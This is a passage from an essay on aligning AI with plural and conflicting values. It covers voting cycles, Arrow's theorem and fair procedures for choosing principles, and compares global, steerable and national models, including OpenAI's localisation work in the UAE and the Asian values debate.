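An engineer may think this problem is irrelevant, since the system has to do something with the next post. The economist Amartya Sen's account of rational choice partly answers this objection, because it allows a choice to be justified if no alternative is better, even if the chosen option isn't the best. A platform could then adopt either order without pretending to have calculated the answer.

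A system without a fixed scale could also go wrong by reversing its choices. Suppose a platform replaces the open policy (100 and 40) with a slightly botched restrictive one (89 and 59), and a year later returns to a neglected version of the open one (98 and 39). By the test in the table, neither new policy is worse than the one it replaces, but the platform ends up with less of both goods than it started with. A system with one fixed scale would never do this, which is an advantage of single objectives. Broome's remedy is to treat an earlier choice as binding unless one is prepared to disown it. For a platform, that would mean recording why it chose a policy and requiring a reason to reverse it, rather than deciding afresh with every post.

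### What a designer can do

A designer can keep the objectives separate for as long as possible. In the earlier example, warning labels (96 and 60) beat the restrictive policy at every weight and the open policy at every weight above 0.2, which covers the whole range that counted as reasonable. The choice between open and restrictive seemed impossible partly because nobody had looked for another option. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) similarly recommends keeping several measures of ideas such as fairness, even inconsistent ones, because each may capture how a different group understands the idea.

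Sometimes no such option exists. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a system with separate objectives must still select one policy when it acts. It can use a hidden weight, break the tie arbitrarily or ask a human each time, which is too slow for millions of posts. The argument is sound, but relying on humans is more practical than it suggests, because they can choose a rule for a type of case and leave the system to apply it. An arbitrary choice is also less objectionable when the options are on a par, provided that the platform admits the choice is arbitrary and treats similar posts alike.

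Constraints remove the need to weigh values in the cases they cover, but two constraints can conflict, as when protecting one person's right to speak endangers another's life. Written principles have the same limit. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites recent findings that the principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of the comparisons used to train models. Somebody then has to interpret them, and much of that interpretation is visible only in what the model writes once people are using it.

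### When majorities go in circles

Handing the choice to people raises the problem of which people, and how to combine their answers. Suppose that a cartoon mocking the founder of a religion is circulating in a country where such cartoons have led to riots. The platform can leave it open, label it or remove it, and three groups of equal size disagree:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
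|---|---|---|---|
| A | Open | Labelled | Removed |
| B | Labelled | Removed | Open |
| C | Removed | Open | Labelled |

Group C wants the cartoon removed, but thinks labelling it is worse than leaving it open, because a label draws attention to the insult without taking it down. Groups A and C prefer open to labelled, A and B prefer labelled to removed, and B and C prefer removed to open. Each option therefore loses to another by two to one, although every group's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

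When majority preferences form a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the outcome. If the platform first holds a vote between leaving the cartoon open and labelling it, then puts the winner against removal, removal wins. If it starts with labelling against removal, the cartoon stays open, and if it starts with removal against leaving it open, the cartoon is labelled. In each case, the platform could truthfully report that a majority backed every step.

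The cycle disappears if group C has a more ordinary ranking, with removed first, labelled second and open last. Labelled then beats open with the votes of B and C, and beats removed with the votes of A and B. All three groups now see the options as lying on one line from open to removed. Each group has a single favourite and likes options less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that under these conditions the median voter's favourite wins.

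Suppose that 30 people in 100 want the cartoon open, 45 want a label and 25 want removal. If they line up in that order, the people in the middle want a label. A label beats open by 70 votes to 30, because the people who want removal prefer a label to open. It beats removal by 75 to 25, because the people who want the cartoon open prefer a label to removal. With three options, a cycle can occur only if somebody ranks the middle option last, as group C first did.

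The median result is a limited guide to policy because it ignores how strongly people feel, so 51 people with a mild preference can outvote 49 whose safety is at stake. It also depends on whether each country or each person gets one vote. Suppose two countries of 10 million people each want the cartoon left up and one of 100 million wants it removed. The cartoon stays up if the vote is by country but comes down if it is by person.

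#### Three issues do not fit on one line

A shared AI system needs policies on more than speech. Suppose three societies must choose one of three policy packages, each given separate scores from 1 to 3 for how strongly it protects speech, privacy and personal autonomy. All three societies want more of each protection, but the first cares most about speech, the second about privacy and the third about autonomy, and each votes only on the issue it cares about most.

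| Package | Speech | Privacy | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

X beats Y on speech and autonomy, Y beats Z on speech and privacy, and Z beats X on privacy and autonomy. The votes form a cycle again, although this time nobody holds an unusual opinion about labels. A single AI system that kept its objectives separate, but compared packages by counting how many objectives favoured each one, would produce the same cycle.

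A country's position on one issue is a poor guide to its position on another. Support for removing a hateful post did not follow countries' individualism scores, and neither did concern about controlling one's data. The median would be a reasonable compromise if individualism and collectivism were the two ends of one line and each society had the same position on it for every issue, but the evidence is against this.

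#### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting isn't the only method that fails. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered every possible rule that turns the rankings of two or more people into one group ranking of three or more options. He asked such a rule to meet four conditions:

- it accepts any combination of individual rankings and always produces a group ranking without cycles;
- if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group;
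- the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two;
- no single person's ranking always decides the result.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four. Majority voting fails the first, as the cartoon shows. Giving points for rankings fails the third. Suppose three people rank open first, labelled second and removed last, while two rank labelled first, removed second and open last. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, labelled gets 7 points, open 6 and removed 2. If the platform drops removal, which nobody ranked first, and gives 1 point for a first place, open beats labelled by 3 points to 2.

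Developers can get round Arrow's theorem by asking people to rate options rather than only rank them, because average ratings always give a consistent order. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes current training in roughly this way, as optimising for averaged human preferences. But averaging assumes that one person's 4 out of 5 means the same as another's, so it still needs a common scale across people. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that companies often present averaging as democratic although it smooths over legitimate differences between groups.

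### Fair ways to choose principles

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, thinks developers should not wait for philosophers to find the true moral theory. Even someone who had found it could not expect to persuade everyone else, so building it into AI would mean imposing it on those who disagree. He therefore looks for fair ways to choose principles while people still disagree, and *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* discusses three.

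An overlapping consensus, an idea from John Rawls, is an agreement on principles that people accept for different reasons. Gabriel's main candidate is human rights, which some people support because life is sacred and others because rights promote welfare. In the cartoon case, a cleric, a liberal and a police chief could all agree that nobody may kill the artist and that a platform must remove calls to burn down a neighbourhood. They would not agree about the cartoon, and each could cite human rights law, which allows some restrictions on speech. Gabriel notes that the most widely accepted rights rule out some actions but give little guidance on the rest. Shared words can also hide disagreement. A 2019 review of 84 sets of AI principles found convergence on ideas such as fairness and privacy, but differences in how those ideas were interpreted. Africa, Central Asia and Latin America were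 underrepresented.

Gabriel's second procedure is Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society or their own moral beliefs. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested part of this in five studies with 2,508 participants (*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, 2023). People who did not know their own position more often chose principles for AI that prioritized the worst-off, apparently because they thought more about fairness rather than because they feared risk.

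Somebody behind the veil might turn out to be the artist, an offended believer or a shopkeeper whose street is in the path of a riot. To protect the worst-off, they would first have to decide whether a silenced artist is worse off than a shopkeeper whose shop has burned down, the comparison they had hoped to avoid. The experiments also hid people's positions but not their beliefs, and the dispute over the cartoon is mostly about beliefs. Setting beliefs aside is harder, and perhaps less fair than it sounds, because a believer who has to forget her faith can no longer see why the cartoon is worse than any other rude drawing.

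The third procedure is social choice, which means adding up people's views or holding a vote. Gabriel accepts that Arrow's theorem and similar results rule out a perfect method, but he values voting because it can make a decision legitimate by giving people a chance to reject the rule they would live under. He discusses a proposal to hold votes only on an AI system's most basic rules and delegate the details, so the public would not have to vote on individual cases such as a single cartoon.

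Gabriel suggests combining the procedures, which helps avoid cycles. If an agreed principle rules out removal whenever a label would work as well, only two options remain, and a majority vote between two options can't produce a cycle. But that gives power to whoever decides whether a label would work as well.

#### People who are affected but not asked

In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling apply this reasoning to two popular aims for AI models: to follow human intentions, and to be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both aims give too little guidance when several parties are involved, and don't adequately address the need to justify a system to everyone it affects. They propose aligning AI with principles produced by fair processes. In the hospital case, the father would be owed a justification even when his daughter is the user. In the cartoon case, the artist,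 the believers and the shopkeeper would be owed one, so a platform could not justify removing the cartoon just by saying that the government had asked for it.

Holding a fair process for every type of case would take a lot of time and effort. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that systems use less demanding approximations of what the parties would agree to. Approximations may work well for queueing or sharing costs, where most people reason similarly. They are risky for the cartoon, because language models understate how much societies differ, and nobody has the chance to refuse an agreement that a model has simulated.

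A collectivist could make the more basic objection that the procedures are individualist from the start. Gabriel begins from the conviction that people are free and equal. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) counts a moral disagreement as reasonable only if both sides are compatible with basic liberal values, such as respect for individual rights and tolerance of different ways of life. The view that a community may forbid blasphemy outright might fail that test before anyone has heard the argument for it. The objection has some force, but a procedure that gave elders or officials more say than others would need a justification that the others could accept, and there are few such justifications in history. Equal standing also doesn't determine the outcome, since equals can vote for strict limits on speech.

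According to MINT, a research group to which Schuster and Kilov belong, the two examined three current methods: crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and training on written principles. They concluded that where reasonable people disagree, none of these methods gives enough reason to believe that a model's controversial answers are right, or enough political legitimacy to impose them.

### What alignment researchers mean by "pluralism"

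Many alignment researchers now call their methods pluralistic. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed such projects for an October 2024 talk, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, and found that many had no basis in any theory of value pluralism. Researchers chose which values to study, whom to ask and how to combine the answers, but seldom explained these choices.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, separates two levels of decision. First-order choices define and measure the values. Second-order choices determine who has the authority to make first-order choices, and by what process. A company that is open only about its first-order choices risks what she calls "pluralistic value-washing", in which a show of diversity hides a method that is still monist. For example, a platform that asked people in twelve countries to rate the cartoon and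 trained its model on the average would reduce their many opinions to a single number.

A related framework, in *Value pluralism and AI value alignment*, names five things to examine: criteria, origin, measurement, aggregation and legitimacy. For the cartoon, a company might have to choose between options like these:

| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria: which values count | Free expression and physical safety | Also reverence for what others hold sacred |
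| Origin: whose values | The platform's users | Everyone in the country, including people who would be caught in a riot |
| Measurement | Ratings of single posts | Discussion of general rules |
| Aggregation | An average | A majority vote, with protection for minorities |
| Legitimacy: who approves the method | The company | A court or an elected body |

The left-hand column would probably lead to a more permissive rule than the right-hand one, before anyone had given an opinion about the cartoon. Kasirzadeh proposes that developers publish such choices on "value cards" so that outsiders can compare systems.

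She also argues that there is no single correct way to implement pluralism, and that treating pluralism as good for everyone contradicts it. This is a convincing warning about methods, since a society may have good reasons to prefer a council to a survey. But Berlin was describing how values are related, not prescribing a method of consultation, so her argument is not an objection to his. Even a government that consults nobody faces a real conflict between liberty and order, whether or not it admits that anything is lost.

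## Should one model serve everyone, or should each society have its own?

A company whose users disagree about values can still sell them all the same model. It can train the model to describe the disagreement, to adopt whichever outlook a user names, or to give each answer about as often as people in a given population would. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues call these designs Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. Alternatively, each society could build or commission its own model.

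To compare the designs, suppose someone asks whether the law should make adult children support their elderly parents. Singapore passed such a law in 1995. Elsewhere, many people think that this duty is a private matter or that the state should pay.

| Design | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Range of reasonable views | Explains the cases for a legal duty, for a moral duty without a law, and for public pensions |
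| Steerable | Argues from filial duty if the user asks for a Confucian view, and from personal liberty if the user asks for a libertarian one |
| Matched to a population | Answers "yes" in 60 conversations out of 100, if 60% of the population would |
| National model | Gives the answer its developers think right for the country, perhaps by defending the existing law |

### A model that presents the range of views

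In political science, the Overton window is the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Developers could survey people, group similar answers, discard those with too little support, and train a model to combine the rest in one reply.

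It is difficult to decide which views are reasonable enough for the model to present. If developers set the threshold too low, the model presents a fringe opinion as the equal of a common one. The model could also state how much support each view has, but models do this poorly. If developers set the threshold by national opinion, a view could count as reasonable in Singapore but not in Sweden.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two ways a reply can fall short. Coverage is the share of people's defensible views that the reply includes, and validity is the share of the reply's views that people hold or find defensible. If there are four defensible views about supporting parents, and a reply lists five views, including three of those four, its coverage is 75% and its validity is 60%. Both figures depend on who proposed the four views and who judged them defensible.

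Current models leave out many views. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 60 questions with a US-representative sample of 1,208 people. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on a scale where 1 means full coverage. Training can help. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), small models trained to give several perspectives did better than larger ones that were only instructed to. But *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer views once a user had revealed a belief. A woman who begins by complaining that her brother pays nothing towards their mother's care may therefore hear fewer arguments against a legal duty to contribute than someone who asks neutrally.

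### A model that adopts a named outlook

Developers can make a model steerable by training it to follow descriptions of an outlook, or by building a separate reward for each outlook. Someone must decide which outlooks to allow. Broad labels also encourage stereotypes, since a request for "the Indian view" of supporting parents has no single correct answer.

Some political outlooks are hard to get from a model. *POW* (2025) found that most of the models it tested would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, left or right, or for positions that combine free-market economics with social liberalism. Assigning a model a nationality can also shift its political opinions in ways the user didn't request. In *The Hidden Bias* (2025), telling models to answer as a person from the United States moved several of them towards right-wing economics and social authoritarianism, while "a person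 from Canada" often had the opposite effect. A model that adapted to nationality in this way would serve an American socialist badly.

Naming a country only partly corrects a model's default values, so researchers have also tried activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, steering consistently made texts more local than instructions alone did, especially in larger models, but the effect varied greatly between countries. Steering towards Japan also made the output more similar to that for South Korea and China. The researchers see this as a sign that the model has coherent knowledge of the region, but a South Korean reader might see it as a failure to distinguish between neighbouring countries.

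In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tried to move three open models along the two axes of the World Values Survey map. Pushing a model along one axis also shifted it along the other, whichever steering method they used. People's answers to the survey show a similar correlation, so the model may have learned a real pattern. Such a model would still be hard to steer towards the values of someone who doesn't fit that pattern, such as a devout believer who campaigns for free expression.

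### A model that matches a population

A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Developers could try to build one by training on more text from that population or on its survey answers. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to make the match worse. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to international survey questions with those of people in several countries. They used a distance measure that is zero when two distributions of answers are identical. For one version of Llama 2, the distance from Japanese respondents was 0.40 before fine-tuning and 0.55 after it. The distance between Japanese and American respondents was only 0.26, so the model matched Japan poorly even before fine-tuning.

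*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that fine-tuning does not destroy much variety. It found that fine-tuned models drop irrelevant answers and combine several of the original model's answers into one longer reply. On this account, the variety once spread across replies now appears within each one. That may well be true of open-ended questions, but the low coverage scores show that replies still leave much out.

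This design works better for researchers simulating a survey than for people seeking advice. A man who asks once about supporting his parents gets one answer, in effect chosen at random, and doesn't learn what the other 40% of the population thinks. The model would also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, unless developers excluded some. And a product with users everywhere has no obvious population to match.

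### Learning from people in several countries

All three designs require a model that can express different values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta tested this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday requests and chose among four replies generated by language models. The researchers had selected three of the replies by hand, so that two expressed opposite values, such as traditional and secular or survival and self-expression, and the third was balanced. People in every country differed widely. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, almost all gave secular and self-expressive replies, and their scores matched only 41% of the human ones. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival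 values.

This uniformity affects training, because raters can only choose among the replies they see. When a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", some people prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others prefer a secular one. If raters see four replies and all are secular, the model cannot learn from their choices that anyone wanted a religious one. When the four replies were sampled independently, as is usual, only 15% of sets included at least one traditional reply, averaged across models. When Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write four replies representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

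They then trained two Llama models to express each kind of value. With the usual candidate replies, the fine-tuned models expressed the intended value better than the originals only about half the time, close to chance. With the more varied replies, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time. The requests came from an older dataset, PRISM, and another language model both chose the preferred replies and judged the results. These tests show that varied candidates make a value learnable, but not that users in Brazil or India would prefer the resulting model.

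Meta used the new method to collect its Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, about two-thirds of them in languages other than English. The dataset gives developers far better data than they had before, but a preference for one reply over another may have little to do with values. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, analysed the reasons people gave for their choices in PRISM conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with a reply's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) improved predictions of minority cultures' preferences, but the preferences it emphasised often concerned tone, style or depth. A model trained this way might learn how a Brazilian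 user likes to receive advice about her parents, but not what she thinks she owes them.

Yao and colleagues had more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore rank the values that guided their answers to concrete questions. A person's results on a standard values questionnaire predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a real situation only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Demographic groups within one culture differed almost as much as the cultures did (0.306 and 0.354 on the same measure). Language models that played members of these cultures showed less variety than the people did. In nearly every culture, the models' answers were closer to what participants believed their community valued than to what participants valued themselves. A model steered to represent a society can therefore repeat what people there believe their society values,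 even after many of them have privately changed their minds.

### National models and localised versions

A country that doesn't want to depend on foreign companies can train its own model on text in its language and hire local raters. Abu Dhabi has invested heavily in this approach. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre, produced the models Falcon and Noor. *OpenAI expands to Middle East in new partnership with G42* (Arab News) describes the institute as supported by the emirate's government. In October 2026 Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the Abu Dhabi company Inception42 presented Jais 3. *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) describes the model as designed to master Arabic dialects. The Jais platform can transcribe dialects from 19 Arab countries.

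A model fluent in a local dialect helps people whom English-centred models serve badly, but fluency doesn't guarantee local values. The first Jais model (2023) learned from more English text than Arabic. All four Chinese models that researchers could place on the cultural map fell in the same half as the Western ones. National ownership mainly determines who can change a model, and in a state without free elections, that may be only the government.

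Cost is the other obstacle. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, published on 6 February 2026, argues that only a few countries can develop the most capable models, so most will have to rely on localisation, which means adapting an existing general model to a country's language, law and norms. In every deployment, OpenAI forbids using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life. In its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, localisation may change language and tone but not the substance or balance of facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, the reply must state what type of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything added.

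OpenAI was then testing a version for students in Estonia that used the local curriculum and teaching methods. Adapting a history lesson to the Estonian syllabus raises few of the problems in this debate, because students can still ask the model about anything else.

A second project was harder to reconcile with the policy. On the day OpenAI published the policy, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the company was working on a version for the government of the United Arab Emirates. G42 is an AI group whose chairman is the president's brother and national security adviser. The version would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI planned to fine-tune an existing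 model and to keep offering the global ChatGPT in the country, with notices wherever Emirati law restricted an answer.

A model cannot both preserve the balance of facts and follow a government's line where the two differ. But OpenAI's promises about facts and notices cover consumer products, and may not cover a version for officials. The promise of a notice also refers to legal requirements. If a government informally asked for kinder answers about its ruler, no law would require the change, and a company could decide that it owed users no explanation.

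Since then, the partnership has grown mainly in other directions. In November 2026 Abu Dhabi signed four agreements with OpenAI on government services, energy, investment and education, according to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*. The emirate also began a pilot in which AI helps check food imports while officials make the final decisions. These projects don't settle whether officials will use a chatbot that follows the monarchy's line. Middle East AI News' *abu dhabi firm named openai partner* reports that since August, business customers in the UAE have had the option of having OpenAI's models process their requests inside the country. This option changes where the data goes without changing the models' values.

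The aims of such partnerships have also shifted. When OpenAI (2025) launched its programme for countries, it offered citizens a customised ChatGPT "localized in their language and for their culture" and promised to spread "democratic AI", which included preventing governments from using AI to amass control. Its first partner was the UAE, a monarchy without competitive national elections. The November 2026 agreement with Chile covers public administration, training civil servants and helping start-ups. According to *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026), the agreement is not binding and does not specify any investment.

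### A universal minimum

OpenAI's fixed limits are a company's version of an older idea, that every society must respect certain human rights whatever its customs. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The main argument for such a minimum is that the people who most need protection often have the least influence over local norms. If each society's model followed only that society's rules, a persecuted minority would get its persecutors' opinions from the model too. People can also support a minimum through an overlapping consensus, in which they agree that persecution is wrong without agreeing on why.

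Critics reply that the minimum carries Western assumptions. When the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was adopted in 1948, most of Africa and much of Asia were under colonial rule and had no vote. The declaration consists mostly of individual rights, and duties to the community appear in only one article, near the end. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, from 1981, also gives rights to peoples and lists individual duties, including a duty to maintain one's parents in case of need. An AI company that treated the declaration as the whole of human rights would miss an answer to the question about elderly parents that many African governments have endorsed.

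The history is less one-sided than this objection suggests. Peng Chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon were among the declaration's main drafters, and Hansa Mehta of India had "all men" changed to "all human beings" in its first article. An idea's origin also does not determine who may use it, since anti-colonial movements appealed to rights against European empires. The objection is stronger against the way companies interpret broad terms. Almost everyone can recognise a ban on helping with torture, but a ban on "undermining human autonomy" could either forbid an assistant to let a family decide about a patient's treatment or require it to respect a patient who wants the family to decide. If an American company alone decides what such a term means, a universal principle can become an American rule. A narrower minimum weakens this objection but leaves more to local rulers.

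Nathan Gardels, editor-in-chief of the magazine *Noema*, concludes that aligning AI with universal values must above all mean recognising that societies have different values. He contrasts a Western "sovereign individual" with a Chinese person embedded in a community, and cites an order by China's internet regulator that AI must embody core socialist values. But the order shows what the regulator wants, and Chinese models' refusals on political topics fit state instructions better than they fit a general cultural preference for harmony.

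### The "Asian values" debate

Governments and their critics argued about the same confusion in the 1990s. In spring 1993, representatives of Asian states met in Bangkok to prepare for a United Nations conference on human rights. Their Bangkok Declaration accepted that human rights are universal, but called for them to be considered "bearing in mind the significance of national and regional particularities". It also stressed sovereignty and non-interference, and opposed making development aid conditional on human rights. Non-governmental organisations from across the region had met there just before the governments and issued their own declaration, which supported cultural pluralism but rejected practices that violate universal rights, including women's rights.

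Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister from 1959 to 1990, gave the best-known defence of Asian distinctiveness in a 1994 interview with Fareed Zakaria for *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that Americans had expanded the individual's right to behave or misbehave at the expense of an orderly society. In the East, he said, people saw the individual as part of a family and mainly wanted a well-ordered society in which everyone could enjoy their freedoms. He didn't claim there was a single Asian model, and he valued the family partly as protection against an overgrown state, so his argument is more than an excuse for authoritarian rule. His government did, however, restrict the press and its opponents.

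In a 1997 lecture, *Human Rights and Asian Values*, Amartya Sen argued that Asia, with about 60% of the world's population, has no values that set it apart as a whole. Its traditions also contain arguments for liberty. In the third century BC, the Indian emperor Ashoka's stone edicts called for tolerance of all sects, and in the 1590s the Mughal emperor Akbar defended religious freedom while the Inquisition was active in Europe. Confucius advised a man serving a prince to tell the prince the truth even if it offended him. European thinkers such as Plato and Augustine, meanwhile, often put order before freedom. People who use "Asian values" to justify censorship are usually in power, and the dissidents they imprison are also Asian. Sen denied that ministers and officials alone can interpret their people's culture.

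Sen's examples refute the claim that Asian traditions exclude liberty, but they don't show how much order people in Asia want today, since a selection of old texts can support either side. Yao and colleagues' survey of four Asian societies suggests that the answer depends on the subject. On law, rights and social justice, participants gave conformity somewhat more weight than self-direction (0.201 versus 0.153). On personal life choices, they gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity (0.361 versus 0.115). The samples were not meant to match each country's population exactly, but a model built on Lee's contrast would have misjudged these participants' priorities in private life.

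### Two risks

One global model could make societies more alike. In *Technocultural Pluralism*, Osoba (2020) thought a single worldwide culture of technology was unlikely, because local values and data laws shape technology and cultures have stayed different despite centuries of contact. Laws have diverged, but the models' default values have not. If millions of people ask for advice about their parents and get similar reasons for putting themselves first, some may come to see other reasons as old-fashioned. Arthur Mensch, co-founder of the French AI company Mistral, raised a related worry, saying that American models shape people's cultural understanding of the world and that French and American values differ in "subtle but important ways".

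Giving each society its own model would help less than it appears. Meta's team got more varied training material by asking one model for four different replies than by sampling replies from 21 models. A country could pay for its own model and still get one with the same lean as the others, unless its developers deliberately collected other answers and trained on them.

Giving each society its own model carries a different danger, because the model can entrench stereotypes of the culture or the version of it that rulers prefer. A model that describes Korean beliefs to a young woman in Seoul may repeat what people think their neighbours believe, which could discourage her from finding out that many of them agree with her. A state that controls the model can also remove its opponents' arguments. Albergotti expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media, because people can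 run small open models on their phones. That will help determined dissidents more than the many people who use whatever their school or employer provides.

State control is worse for the people it affects than a global model's lean. Someone who dislikes that lean can usually ask for another view, but users of a model that withholds a view may not know the view exists. However, the global lean reaches far more people and can arise without anyone ordering it. A shared model with local languages, laws and examples avoids the worst of both dangers if it presents the range of views on contested questions, lets users choose an outlook, and labels every restriction a government requires.

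Such a model would still need evidence of what people in each society think, and no single body can supply it. For example, Singapore's ministries are the right source for what the law requires children to pay their parents, but a poor source for whether Singaporeans think that law is just. A representative survey is better evidence of that, provided people can answer safely and the researchers report minority views as well as the average. Community organisations and religious scholars can explain the reasons behind a view, but they speak only for those who accept their authority, and members who dissent are just as much a part of the culture.
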